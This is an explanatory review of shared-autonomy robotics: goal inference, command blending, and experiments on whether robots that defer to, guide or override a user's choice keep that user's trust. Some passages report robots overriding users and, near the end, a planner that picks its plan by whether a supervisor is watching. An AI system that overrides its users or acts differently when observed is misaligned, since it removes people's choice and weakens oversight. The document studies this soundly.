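# Trust and disuse in shared autonomy when the system defers to or overrides a person's choice

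## What is shared autonomy, and what does it mean for a system to defer?

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated system control one task together, so that each movement depends on both the person's input and the system's own decisions. Much of the research concerns robot arms for people with limited use of their own arms, though engineers have also applied the idea to computer cursors, exoskeletons and small aircraft. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, trace it to 1963, when an engineer, Goertz, proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator moved the controls imprecisely. The usual reason for sharing control is still that the interface is poor. A joystick moves along two or three axes, while a research arm may have seven joints, so picking up a bottle with the joystick alone is slow and tiring.

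*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple disagreement. Two bottles stand on a table, and a robot arm can go to only one of them first. A person with a joystick steers the arm towards the left bottle, while the robot's planning software rates the right one as the better choice.

### Inferring the goal and blending the commands

The system must estimate what the person wants before the two can disagree, and usually its only evidence is how the person moves the joystick. In the standard Bayesian method, the system assigns a probability to each possible goal. Each time the person moves the stick, the system multiplies each probability by how likely that movement would be from someone with that goal, then rescales the results to add up to one.

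The system then combines two commands, usually velocities. Dragan and Srinivasa called the general scheme policy blending, and Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, still use its linear form:

u = (1 − a)·u_h + a·u_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the command the robot would give on its own, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the system's confidence in the inferred goal. At a = 0 the person has full control, and at a = 1 the robot does.

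As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two bottles stand ahead of the gripper, one to the left and one to the right, and the system starts by giving each a probability of 0.5 of being the one the person wants. Its designer assumes that a person pushes the stick left 60% of the time when they want the left bottle and 20% of the time when they want the right one, for example to correct an overshoot. After one push to the left, the system calculates 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the left bottle and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the right. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A second push to the left changes them to 0.90 and 0.10.

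The system still has to turn these probabilities into a value for a. One method, used in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), measures confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. That gap is 0.5 after the first push and 0.8 after the second, and this example sets a equal to it. The person is pushing straight left at 10 cm per second, so u_h = (−10, 0), with the sideways speed first and the forward speed second. The robot would head diagonally for the left bottle, with u_r = (−6, 8). (This direction would change as the arm moved, but the example ignores that.) The arm moves at (−8, 4) after one push and (−6.8, 6.4) after two. Although the person has only pushed left, the arm is now moving forward almost as fast as sideways, which is roughly what it takes to reach the bottle.

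Dragan and Srinivasa suggest another way to calculate confidence, c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. With a cut-off of 40 cm, a gripper 10 cm from the bottle gives a confidence of 0.75. They also note that designers must choose how strongly the value of a responds to confidence. "Timid" assistance keeps this value small even when confidence is high, and "aggressive" assistance lets it grow large even when confidence is low.

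### Which bottle, and how to reach it

In the worked example, the robot ended up with four-fifths of the control, and the person still got the left bottle. The value a measures how much of the movement comes from the robot, but it doesn't determine whose choice of bottle prevails, because that depends on where u_r points.

Suppose the robot's command points to the right bottle instead, u_r = (6, 8), while the person keeps pushing left. At a = 0.5 the blend is (−2, 4), a slow drift forward and slightly left that suits neither bottle well. At a = 0.8 it is (2.8, 6.4), so the arm moves right even though the person is pushing left. The sideways motion switches from left to right as a rises past 0.625. The equation and the robot's share of control are the same as before, but the robot now overrides the person's choice.

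Disagreeing with a person about the goal is different from helping them carry it out. Dragan and Srinivasa's method separates the goal from its execution. The robot first predicts the goal, then works out how the user would want the arm to get there. Help with execution often departs from the literal command, on the view that the robot should do what the user wants rather than what a clumsy interface transmits. Someone who wants the bottle on the left has little reason to object if the robot takes a straighter path to it, but if the robot delivers the bottle on the right, they have lost their choice of goal.

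Results about one kind of intervention therefore do not carry over to the other without further argument. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight users teleoperate a robot to grasp one of two objects, and told each user which object to go for. Aggressive assistance was preferable on hard tasks, while opinions split on easier ones. This is evidence about help with execution and about the effects of guessing the goal wrongly, but not about how people react to a robot that has guessed correctly and heads for the other object anyway.

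It is not always clear whether a choice, such as where to grip the bottle, is part of the goal or part of the execution. Dragan and Srinivasa allow the exact grasp to count as part of the goal, and one of the bad choices that Nikolaidis and colleagues have in mind is an unstable grasp. Whether the robot has overridden a choice depends largely on how the designer writes the list of goals. A robot that shifts the person's grip by two centimetres has overridden a choice if the list includes grips, but has only adjusted a movement if the list includes only bottles.

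Confidence can be divided in the same way. In the journal version of their work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself as well as in the user. The controller in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) does this explicitly by multiplying a score for how surely the system has identified the user's intent by a score for how capable the robot is of carrying it out. If the robot is 0.9 sure that the person wants the bottle but only 0.3 sure that it can grasp it, the product is 0.27, so control shifts towards the person even though the goal is fairly clear. The formula also subtracts a term for disagreement between the person's and the robot's commands. When the product equals the midpoint chosen by the designer, the robot's weight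 is 0.50 if the commands agree and about 0.27 if they point in opposite directions. The person's command therefore gets more weight in a conflict, though a robot with high enough scores can still outweigh it.

### Deference, override and guidance

A system defers when it carries out the person's choice even though it rates another option higher. For example, a robot arm goes to the left bottle because the person chose it. The system may still smooth the arm's path and steady its grip, so a robot can defer while controlling most of the movement.

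Override means the system carries out its own choice against the person's input. For example, the person holds the stick to the left, but the arm goes to the bottle on the right.

Guidance lies in between. The person sees the arm move briefly towards the bottle on the right. If they let it continue or move the stick to the right, the arm keeps going. If they keep pushing left, it fetches the left bottle instead. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared all three kinds of robot in a table-clearing experiment with 51 participants.

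In this report, "override" always means that the system prevails over the person. Much of the engineering literature uses the word for the opposite event, in which the person takes control from the machine. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), for example, models this kind of override in systems where control switches between human and machine instead of blending.

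A robot can override a person who is using a joystick because the joystick exerts no force on the robot's arm and only sends a signal, which the software can disregard. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with a person and a robot carrying a table together. If the two push in opposite directions with equal force, the table stays where it is, so the robot has to take a stubborn partner into account to finish the job. With a joystick, a robot built only to maximise task performance would disregard the person every time they chose the worse bottle, so any reason to defer must come from something other than task performance.

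### Who is likely to be right

Sometimes the system has better information than the person. The left bottle may be too heavy for the arm, or the cameras may have located the one on the right more precisely, so a grasp there is less likely to fail. Nikolaidis and colleagues also give the example of someone who stacks a heavy item on top of a fragile one. A person watching from a chair can easily misjudge weight, position and stacking order.

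The person may also know things that the system does not. Perhaps the left bottle holds their medicine, or the right one belongs to a guest. The system can't learn this from a camera, and the person can't easily communicate it with a joystick. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that the human should stay in the lead, partly because autonomous systems often lack common sense and a finer grasp of what people value.

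The person may also want something the designer never listed. If the system's only candidate goals are two bottles and the person is reaching for the glass between them, Bayesian updating will still divide all the probability between the bottles, and the system may become confident in the wrong goal. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, try to reduce this problem by using a language model to generate new goals as the task unfolds. When the joystick input fits none of them, their robot returns full control to the person. That seems a sensible default, because a choice that looks bad may only be one the system has failed to recognise.

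In the laboratory, an experimenter can declare one bottle the better choice. Outside it, an option the system rates higher may not be better for the person, and justifying an override requires evidence that it is.

Some designers would favour deference even where the system is right. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) includes the rule "Defer to People", because users are responsible for what the system does and so must be able to take full control of it. Under the rule, besides not overriding people, a system should not unduly sway their judgement with its outputs, which would count against the more insistent forms of guidance. This argument from responsibility leaves open how much worse the results may get before a user would rather have had the help.

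### Trust, reliance, disuse and misuse

The terms for people's reactions come from older research on autopilots, alarms and factory control. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they found is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and they noted that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

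*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a case of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. It also describes disuse in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With the robot arm, disuse means switching off or refusing help that would have worked. Someone who turns the arm off because it keeps dropping bottles has judged it correctly, so that isn't disuse.

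For Lee and See, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are vulnerable and can't be certain of the outcome. These goals are the person's own. A robot that reliably fetches the right-hand bottle for someone who wants the left-hand one is competent at a task the person did not set, and it is not obvious that this competence should earn trust. Lee and See also distinguish what people learn about a system's performance from what they believe its purpose is. An override that turns out well could plausibly improve a person's impression of the system's performance but damage their impression of its purpose.

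Reliance is what the person actually hands over to the system, so it is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. In Lee and See's account, an attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour only as circumstances allow. People may lack the time to engage a system they trust, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See also list workload and confidence in one's own skill as factors that can intervene. Someone who trusts the arm completely might still steer by hand because the bottle is close, and someone who distrusts it might use it daily because they have no other way to get a drink.

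Disuse can also have causes other than inadequate trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) identifies three causes of misuse and disuse. Two are that operators may not notice they can choose between automated and manual control, and that they may misjudge how useful each would be.

For these reasons a trust rating does not measure use. Nikolaidis and colleagues measured trust with two statements, "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time" and "The robot was trustworthy", which participants rated on a five-point scale after three rounds of the task. The ratings record an attitude at the end of a short session. To learn about disuse, researchers would have to let people turn the robot off, or invite them back and see whether they choose it again. Even within a session, reliance in shared autonomy is a matter of degree, since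 a person can push the joystick against the robot's motion or stop steering without turning the robot off.

### The dilemma

If the left bottle is too heavy and the arm defers to the person's choice, it may drop the bottle, leaving the person worse off. If the arm overrides the choice, it completes the task but may lose the person's trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the common concern that a robot that refuses to comply with an insistent user can damage trust, which may lead to disuse. Farhadi and colleagues make a similar claim about systems that frequently override people without clear justification, which leaves open whether a justified override does less harm.

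The worry is that overriding people lowers their trust and that lower trust leads to disuse. Each step needs its own evidence. The second looks weaker on Lee and See's account, because many other things affect whether an attitude leads to an action. People may also give up a system because they no longer feel that they are the ones acting, however competent they think it is. Deferring may not protect trust either, since a person who watches the arm drop the bottle may blame the arm. Disuse would matter even to a designer who cares only about performance, because an override that improves the result with one bottle loses all the arm's later help if the person then switches it off.

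## Do people trust a robot less when it overrides a worse choice?

The most direct evidence that overriding people lowers their trust is the table-clearing experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues. People gave lower trust ratings to a robot arm that always overrode them than to one that pushed for its own choice but gave way if they insisted. However, they could not tell that their choice was worse, so it is less clear that they were reacting to the override of a *worse* choice.

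### The table-clearing experiment

The researchers recruited 51 people from the local community to steer a robot arm left, right or forward with a joystick. Two bottles stood symmetrically on a table in front of the arm. After two practice sessions, each person said which bottle they wanted the arm to take first. The researchers then set the robot's software to treat the other bottle as the better choice, though the bottles themselves hadn't changed. This represented cases where, for example, one bottle is heavier and should go in the bin first.

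Each participant used only one of the three robots, so that experience with one could not affect their view of another. One robot always overrode the person and one always deferred. The third, the guiding robot, estimated from joystick movements how willing the person was to switch, and kept heading for the better bottle only if they seemed willing enough. Everyone did the task three times and then filled in a questionnaire. Sixteen people used the guiding robot and 17 the deferring one, which leaves 18 for the overriding one.

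The researchers scored each trial at 11 points if the arm reached the better bottle and 10 if it reached the other. The overriding robot scored significantly higher than the guiding robot (p < 0.001), which scored significantly higher than the deferring one (p = 0.001). The design guaranteed the overriding robot a perfect score, because participants could not stop it from reaching the better bottle. The comparison between guiding and deferring is the informative one, because those scores depended on whether people changed their minds.

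With the guiding robot, 9 of 16 people took the arm to the better bottle in the final trial, and 12 of 16 did so in at least one trial. Three people went along with the robot at some point but had returned to their own choice by the end. With the deferring robot, only 2 of 17 ever changed bottles. Of the people who switched, only one told interviewers it was for a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. The arm's movement was enough to make more than half of the group switch, though they had formed their preference only minutes earlier and had little reason to care about it.

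### What happened to trust

The guiding robot scored an average of 3.94 out of 5 for trust, significantly higher than the overriding robot (p = 0.010, meaning a gap this large would appear about one time in a hundred if the type of robot had no effect on trust). The deferring robot scored highest, but not significantly higher than the guiding robot.

A second scale measured how well people felt they and the robot had worked together, and it showed the same pattern. The guiding robot averaged 3.91, again scoring higher than the overriding one (p = 0.017). This adds less evidence than it seems to, because one of the scale's five statements was "The robot was responsive to me", and a robot that ignores the joystick is bound to score low on that.

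The text of the paper gives an average trust rating only for the guiding robot, but the other two can be roughly estimated from the reported tests. If the ratings were about equally spread out in all three groups, the overriding robot averaged around 3.2 and the deferring robot around 4.1. On these estimates, people rated the overriding robot about three-quarters of a point lower than the guiding robot. That is a sizeable drop for three short trials, but the average was still slightly above the middle of the scale, so trust doesn't seem to have collapsed.

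By the same calculation, the groups were too small to show much about the difference in trust between guiding and deferring. The two averages would have had to differ by about 0.6 of a point to reach significance. The results are consistent with guidance causing no loss of trust compared with deference, but also with a loss of nearly 0.8 of a point, which is as much as overriding seems to have reduced trust compared with guidance. Nikolaidis and colleagues claim that their guiding robot retained a high level of trust, and its rating of 3.94 out of 5 supports that, but does not show that people trusted it as much as the deferring robot.

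People answered the two trust statements consistently, but both measure only an overall judgment. They don't distinguish people who think the arm is badly made from people who think it works well but ignores what they want, and a designer would respond to those complaints differently.

The experiment also did not measure disuse, since participants could not turn the arm off and the researchers did not invite them back. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) comes closer to measuring reliance, using a different table-clearing task. Participants worked with the robot online and could step in to put an object on the tray themselves. The researchers recorded these interventions as well as trust ratings. However, the task had no shared joystick, and stepping in to do the robot's job is different from having the robot refuse to do what the person asked.

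### Did people have any reason to think they had chosen badly?

To the participants, neither bottle was better. Someone who pushed the stick left and watched the arm go right saw the robot fail to follow a simple instruction, with no sign that it had a good reason. The arm would have moved the same way if the joystick had been wired backwards. A low trust rating is a sensible response to what they saw, but it is weak evidence of how people react when they can see why a robot overrides them.

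This could bias the result in either direction. A person who can see that the left bottle is too heavy for the arm has a reason to forgive the override, so they might lose less trust than these participants did. But these participants had no stake in which bottle went first. A person whose medicine is in the left bottle would probably mind the override much more. To find out, researchers could make the person's choice visibly worse for half the participants and worse only in the software for the other half.

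The groups may also have started with different expectations. Nikolaidis and colleagues told people using the deferring and guiding robots that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They do not report giving this warning to people using the overriding robot, who needed it most. If those people were not warned, surprise may explain some of their distrust, and some of them may have concluded that the arm was broken. Or everyone may have been warned and the paper left this out.

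The comparison between guiding and deferring survives this problem, because both groups heard the same thing. The comparison between guiding and overriding does not come through as cleanly, since the difference in trust could partly reflect the instructions. This matters because it is the only significant difference in trust between two particular robots that the paper reports. (Overriding must also have scored significantly below deferring on the same test, since the deferring robot scored higher than the guiding one and had a slightly larger group, but that comparison has the same flaw.)

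### Carrying a table

The same research group had already run a similar experiment with a different task. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues first reported it in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, and Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) extended it in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*. Both papers describe the same 69 participants, so they count as one result.

In this study, a person and a mobile robot called HERB carried a table out of a room. They could turn the table so that HERB faced the door or faced away from it. Facing the door was better because it gave HERB's sensor a clear view of the exit, but the researchers did not tell participants about the sensor. To make the worse option attractive, they told participants that the table started slightly rotated in that direction, so it looked closer. They excluded anyone who preferred the robot's option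 from the start, since those people would have had no disagreement with the robot.

Participants took part online, clicking buttons to choose which way to turn the table. If HERB chose the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise the table stayed still, and they saw a message that they and the robot had tried to turn it in different directions.

One group worked with a fixed robot that always turned towards the better position. Another worked with a guiding robot that gave way to people who insisted. The third worked with a robot that learned the person's preference through cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so the person can demonstrate what they want.

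The fixed robot resembles the overriding arm but had less power, because it could block the person but couldn't turn the table alone. Everyone who worked with it eventually gave in, because that was the only way to finish. An overriding arm carries on without the person, and it isn't obvious which robot people would resent more.

Participants agreed more strongly that the guiding robot was trustworthy than that the fixed one was (p = 0.048). This is weak evidence on its own. The researchers also compared the two robots on satisfaction and on how well the person and robot had collaborated, and found no significant difference on either. The trust result would not pass a standard correction for three comparisons, which requires p to be below about 0.017. The researchers suggest that a short session through a user interface may have had little effect on satisfaction. This is plausible, but it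 would also be a reason to expect little effect on trust.

Guidance changed people's behavior about as much as it did in the table-clearing task. In the final round, 57% of people with the guiding robot had switched to the better position, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference (p = 0.036). These percentages correspond to 13 and 6 people out of 23 in each group.

This study is stronger than the later one in one respect, because the researchers tested directly whether the guiding robot was "not worse" than the cross-trained robot, which learned people's preferences. They defined "not worse" as less than half a point lower on the five-point scale. The guiding robot passed this test for trustworthiness (p < 0.001), and it still passed after a correction for testing several ratings. This is evidence that guidance reduces trust little, if at all, which a non-significant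 difference can't provide. But the cross-trained robot did not purely defer to people. It began by pursuing its own preferred position, and a quarter of its partners ended up there. People might have trusted a robot more if it had followed them from the first click, which would have made the test harder for the guiding robot to pass.

People's comments suggest that they tried to explain the robot's behaviour. Several of those who adapted made excuses for it, such as that it had no room to turn the other way or could not move backwards. A few worked out that its goal was to face the door. Some of those who did not adapt to the fixed robot were harsher, and one called it "stubborn". Trust in the fixed robot also tended to be lower among people who were less willing to adapt, although this correlation could easily be chance (r = 0.45, p = 0.091). There was no such pattern with the guiding robot.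 If the correlation is real, the people who lose trust when a robot keeps to its own choice are mainly those who care most about getting their way, and group averages will understate how strongly they react.

In both experiments, people trusted the robot less when it never gave way, and slightly more than half followed one that pushed gently. The similar findings make each result more believable, particularly since the table-carrying study used a different robot and a task in which at least some people could see why the robot disagreed. But both studies were small, and their overlapping teams used the same model of how people adapt and similar questions about trust.

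### What people learn when the robot gives way

Both experiments recorded trust only at the end, so neither shows how it changed during the task. Nikolaidis and colleagues ran a follow-up in which 43 new participants did the table-carrying task with the guiding robot. They did it in two parts of two rounds each, and rated their trust before starting and after every round. At the start of the second part, the robot discarded what it had learned about the person and tried again to guide them.

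People who initially trusted the robot more, and people who were less confident in their own ability, were more likely to go along with it in the first part. Trust was therefore partly a cause of going along with the robot, and possibly also a result of how the robot behaved. A guiding robot will have the most success with people who already trust it.

Among people who held out, trust rose significantly after the robot gave way to them (p < 0.001). The researchers had expected this to make people more open to guidance next time, but it mostly didn't. Only 13% of those who had held out in the first part switched in the second, and the overall share who followed the robot went from 47% to 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who held out had also become more confident in their own ability. The researchers' explanation is that getting the table through the door their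 own way had taught them that their way worked. Everyone in this group had the same robot, so growing familiarity with the task might also explain the rise in trust. Trust stayed about level among those who switched, but they had rated the robot highly from the start, so their ratings had less room to rise.

In a second follow-up, 58 people did the table-carrying task and then a new one, in which they and the robot had to pass each other in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way in the table task, 79% did so again in the hallway. Some said the robot had backed down before and they expected it to do so again. Of those who had gone along with the robot in the table task, only half did so again in the hallway. Some in this group cited the convention of walking on the right, which gave them a reason to insist on their own way that they had lacked in the table task.

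These results complicate the case for guidance. Giving way seems to make people trust the robot more, but it also teaches them that insisting works. Over months of use, a guiding arm might end up deferring to the people who most often choose the wrong bottle. A session of a few rounds is too short to show whether this happens, and neither follow-up had a comparison group with an overriding robot.

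### Later comparisons

A brief search found no replication of the table-clearing experiment and no later study comparing overriding, deferring and guiding in one shared-autonomy task. There are two more recent studies on related questions.

In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), 12 people worked with a robot that recommended actions. They trusted the robot most, and agreed with its recommendations significantly more often, when it adopted their preferences as its own goals. This fits the high rating of the deferring arm. But the sample was very small, and the robot could not override anyone's choice.

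*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a three-way comparison. Thirty people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals while an automated car tried to merge into their lane. Each person encountered three versions of the automated car, 20 times each. One yielded predictably, one drove assertively by being hard to predict, and one switched between these two styles from one encounter to the next. On a seven-point scale, the median trust rating was 5 for the yielding car, 2 for the assertive one and 3 for the one that switched. The difference between the last two was statistically significant (p = 0.0128).

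Drivers also learned to take advantage of the yielding car, pushing further ahead of it over the encounters. Similarly, people in the hallway did not give way once they expected the robot to move.

The comparison with shared autonomy is loose. The two cars were competing for the same piece of road, so the assertive car was not correcting a bad choice for the driver's benefit. The trust question was about whether the car behaved safely, which is narrower than whether it did the right thing. The assertive car was also unpredictable by design, so its low rating may be due as much to that as to its refusal to yield. By contrast, after one trial, anyone could predict what the overriding robot arm would do.

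The car that switched styles raises a doubt about guidance, however. It got drivers to yield about as well as the assertive car did, and they trusted it somewhat more, but its median rating was two points below the yielding car's. It changed style between encounters, based on its recent success and what it inferred about the driver's expectations, whereas the guiding arm responded to the person's insistence while they were still steering. People may be more forgiving of a robot that gives way when they push back than of one that gives way in some encounters but not others.

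## How can a robot decide whether to defer or to insist?

While the person was still steering, the guiding arm in the table-clearing experiment had to estimate whether another move towards the right bottle was likely to change their mind. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave it a mathematical model of how people adapt to robots. The model can be used to calculate precisely when to insist, but the result depends heavily on a penalty that the designer has to choose.

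### What the robot estimates

The robot has to estimate which bottle the person currently wants and their adaptability, α, which is the probability that they switch to the bottle the robot seems to be heading for. The researchers allowed five values of α, from 0 (the person never switches) to 1 (the person switches at once) in steps of 0.25, and assumed that a person's α stays the same throughout the task.

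The person doesn't know the robot's goal either, and has to work it out from how the arm moves. The model assumes that people have a limited memory and judge the robot only by its last few moves. For this task the researchers used only the last move, because most people who changed bottles did so in response to it. If the arm has just moved right, the person assumes it is heading for the bottle on the right. If it has just moved straight ahead, it could be heading for either bottle, so the chance that the person switches is only about half of α.

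After each of the robot's moves, the person pushes the joystick, and the robot updates its estimates of the goal and of α together. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 1 to the person starting out wanting the left bottle, and 0.2 to each of the five values of α. The robot moves right, and the person pushes left. As in the earlier example, assume people push left 60% of the time when they want the left bottle and 20% of the time when they want the right one. The chance of this push is then 0.6 for someone with α = 0, who still wants the left bottle, and 0.2 for someone with α = 1, who has already switched to the right one. For the three values in between, the chances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

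Multiplying each of these by 0.2 and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 for the five values of α. The average α falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. If the robot moves right again and the person pushes left again, the average falls to 0.26. The robot then estimates a 42% chance that this person will never switch, and a 21% chance that the person has switched to the right bottle and made the last push by mistake.

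The robot then plans its next move by predicting how each option would affect the arm's position, the person's goal and its own estimates. This kind of problem is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process because the robot can observe some of the relevant facts, such as where the arm is, but has to estimate others.

### Why disagreement needs a penalty

The joystick can't physically hold the arm back, so a robot rewarded only for reaching the better bottle would go right whatever the value of α, even if it knew the person was stubborn. The researchers therefore penalized disagreement. The robot loses points for every step on which the person wants one bottle and believes the arm is heading for the other. The penalty for an ambiguous step forward is about half that for a clear step to the right, because the person is only half convinced that the robot disagrees.

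This one program can produce all three kinds of robot in the experiment. The robot always overrides without the penalty or with α fixed at 1, and it always defers with α fixed at 0 and equal rewards for the two bottles.

### Working through the published values

Nikolaidis and colleagues set the reward at 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, with a penalty of 0.32 for each step of clear disagreement. Three steps of disagreement add up to a penalty of 0.96, slightly less than the one point gained by reaching the better bottle, and four add up to 1.28. A robot that knew the person would never switch would therefore carry on if it were three steps from the better bottle, but turn back if it were four steps away.

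Something like this happened in the researchers' simulations, where the robot sometimes reached the better bottle even with simulated users whose α was 0. These users had pushed forward at first, and by the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, it was already close to the better bottle and kept going. So the guiding robot gives way to insistent people only if they insist early enough.

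If the person switches with probability α at each step, they take 1/α steps on average, for an expected loss of 0.32/α. Insisting is better than deferring when this loss is less than 1, so α must be above 0.32. With α = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.64, and the robot gains 0.36 overall by insisting. With α = 0.25, the expected loss is 1.28, so deferring is better.

This calculation is simpler than what the robot does. It assumes that the person has unlimited chances to switch, but the penalties stop when the arm reaches a bottle. With ten steps left, the threshold is still about 0.31, but with four it falls to about 0.16, and with three there is no threshold. The calculation also leaves out discounting, by which the robot values later rewards less, and it assumes that the robot knows which bottle the person wants.

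The most important omission is that the robot can learn from a brief attempt. Suppose it is far from both bottles, considers all five values of α equally likely, and can read the person's goal perfectly from the joystick. One clear move to the right has a 50% chance of winning a point but subtracts 0.32, so it gains 0.18 on average. If the person refuses, the average α drops to 0.25, and a second attempt would lose 0.07 on average. The robot should therefore try once and give way if the person refuses. With a noisy joystick, it may need to try for longer. Either way, people who will never switch still face some resistance, because the robot can't identify them without it.

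### The penalty is a guess about trust

The threshold of 0.32 is the penalty divided by the gain from reaching the better bottle. If the better bottle were worth 20 points, the gain would be 10 and the threshold would fall to 0.032. The robot would then keep insisting for up to 31 steps against someone who never gave in. Insisting more when more is at stake is reasonable, but someone has to decide how much disagreement to accept for a better result. The researchers don't report basing their choice of 0.32 on any measurement of trust.

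The model doesn't represent trust itself. It applies the same penalty to the tenth disagreement as to the first, and it treats a person who is about to switch the arm off the same as one who is mildly puzzled. The researchers added the penalty because lost trust may lead to disuse, but nobody in the model can stop using the robot. The fairly high trust ratings for the guiding arm suggest that 0.32 worked tolerably well in three short trials with two bottles. They don't show that it was better than 0.1 or 1, because the researchers tested only one value.

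The assumption that α never changes is also doubtful, since people in the table-carrying follow-up grew more confident after getting their own way. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, let a person's stubbornness grow during the task. A person and a robot carry an object past obstacles, and the robot leads until stubbornness passes 1, after which it follows for the rest of the task. Stubbornness at step k is

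φ(k) = φ(0) · exp(g(k)/η)

where φ(0) is the person's initial stubbornness, g(k) is their accumulated discomfort and η is how tolerant they are. Discomfort rises at each step by the probability that the person would have preferred a different route. For example, take a person with φ(0) = 0.5 and η = 5, and suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that they dislike its route. Discomfort rises by 0.7 a step, stubbornness passes 1 on the fifth step, and the robot gives up the lead.

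This is a better fit than a constant penalty for the common experience of running out of patience. But the formula calculates stubbornness from the preferences the robot predicts, not from how hard this particular person is pulling the other way. Mahmud and colleagues collected feedback from 20 people, but they used simulation to demonstrate the benefits of switching leaders.

The automated car that Mun and colleagues tested in merging traffic uses a number, β, to set the trade-off between preserving trust and influencing the driver. At 0 the car aims only to preserve trust, and at 1 it aims only to influence the driver. The version that switched styles used only these two extremes. It became assertive when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield.

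But "trust" in this controller means the driver can predict the car and expects it to be accommodating. The car never estimates whether the driver trusts it. In simulation, a car that was assertive but predictable had no more influence than the yielding car, and the researchers concluded that a car loses influence by being predictable. This is weak evidence about real drivers, because the researchers had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when uncertain about the car and aggressive when certain.

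### Planning with an estimate of trust

To take trust into account, a robot would need to estimate it, know what raises and lowers it, and know how it affects what people do. Chen and colleagues modeled all three in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. For each object, the person can either let the robot move it or step in and move it themselves. If the robot succeeds, the team earns 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the robot drops the object, the team loses nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. If the person steps in, the team scores 0.

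The researchers treated trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7 and used data from 222 online participants to learn how it changes. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed level or fell slightly when the person stepped in. A failure reduced trust more when trust was higher.

To predict whether someone will step in, the model first converts their trust into b, the probability they give to the robot succeeding with that object. It then calculates the expected score, v, and from that the chance that they let the robot continue:

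v = b × (score for success) + (1 − b) × (score for failure)

P(let it continue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

Someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of moving the glass safely expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points, and lets it try 86% of the time. If they put the chance at 60%, the expected score is −1.8 and they let it try only 14% of the time. For a plastic bottle, the same drop in confidence only reduces the probability that they let it try from 71% to 65%. A robot that has to move the glass should therefore earn the person's trust by moving the bottles first.

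The researchers tested this strategy against a robot that ignored trust and began with the most valuable object, the glass. Both robots always succeeded. In an online study of 201 people, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can, and their teams scored significantly higher (p = 0.006). In a study of 20 people with a real robot, those with the trust-aware version stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can, and their teams again scored significantly higher (p = 0.004).

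This is good evidence that the order of tasks affects how much people rely on a robot, but weaker evidence that the robot needs to track trust. The researchers didn't test a fixed rule of starting with the easy objects, which might have worked just as well. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, but the trust-aware robot did better because people trusted it by the time it reached for the glass.

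The model also treats trust only as confidence in the robot's ability, so a robot that keeps succeeding keeps gaining trust. An arm that fetched the right bottle every time against the person's wishes would presumably count as a success, yet people gave the overriding arm lower trust ratings than the guiding one. To plan for shared autonomy, the model would need to learn separately how trust changes when the robot succeeds at something the person didn't want. Newer models are beginning to include more kinds of events. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for example, estimates hidden trust from the robot's performance and the apologies, promises, denials or explanations it gives after a failure.

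Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, studied a robot whose supervisor could watch it work or do something else. The robot could follow the plan the supervisor expected, or a more efficient one that would look wrong because the supervisor's map differed from the robot's. The model assumes that supervisors who watch gain trust when they see the expected plan and may lose it when they see the other one. It also assumes that supervisors who don't watch gain trust when the job gets done. The robot therefore followed the expected plan at the two lower of four trust levels and the more efficient plan at the two higher ones. People filled in a trust questionnaire after each round, so the robot did not have to infer trust from their behaviour.

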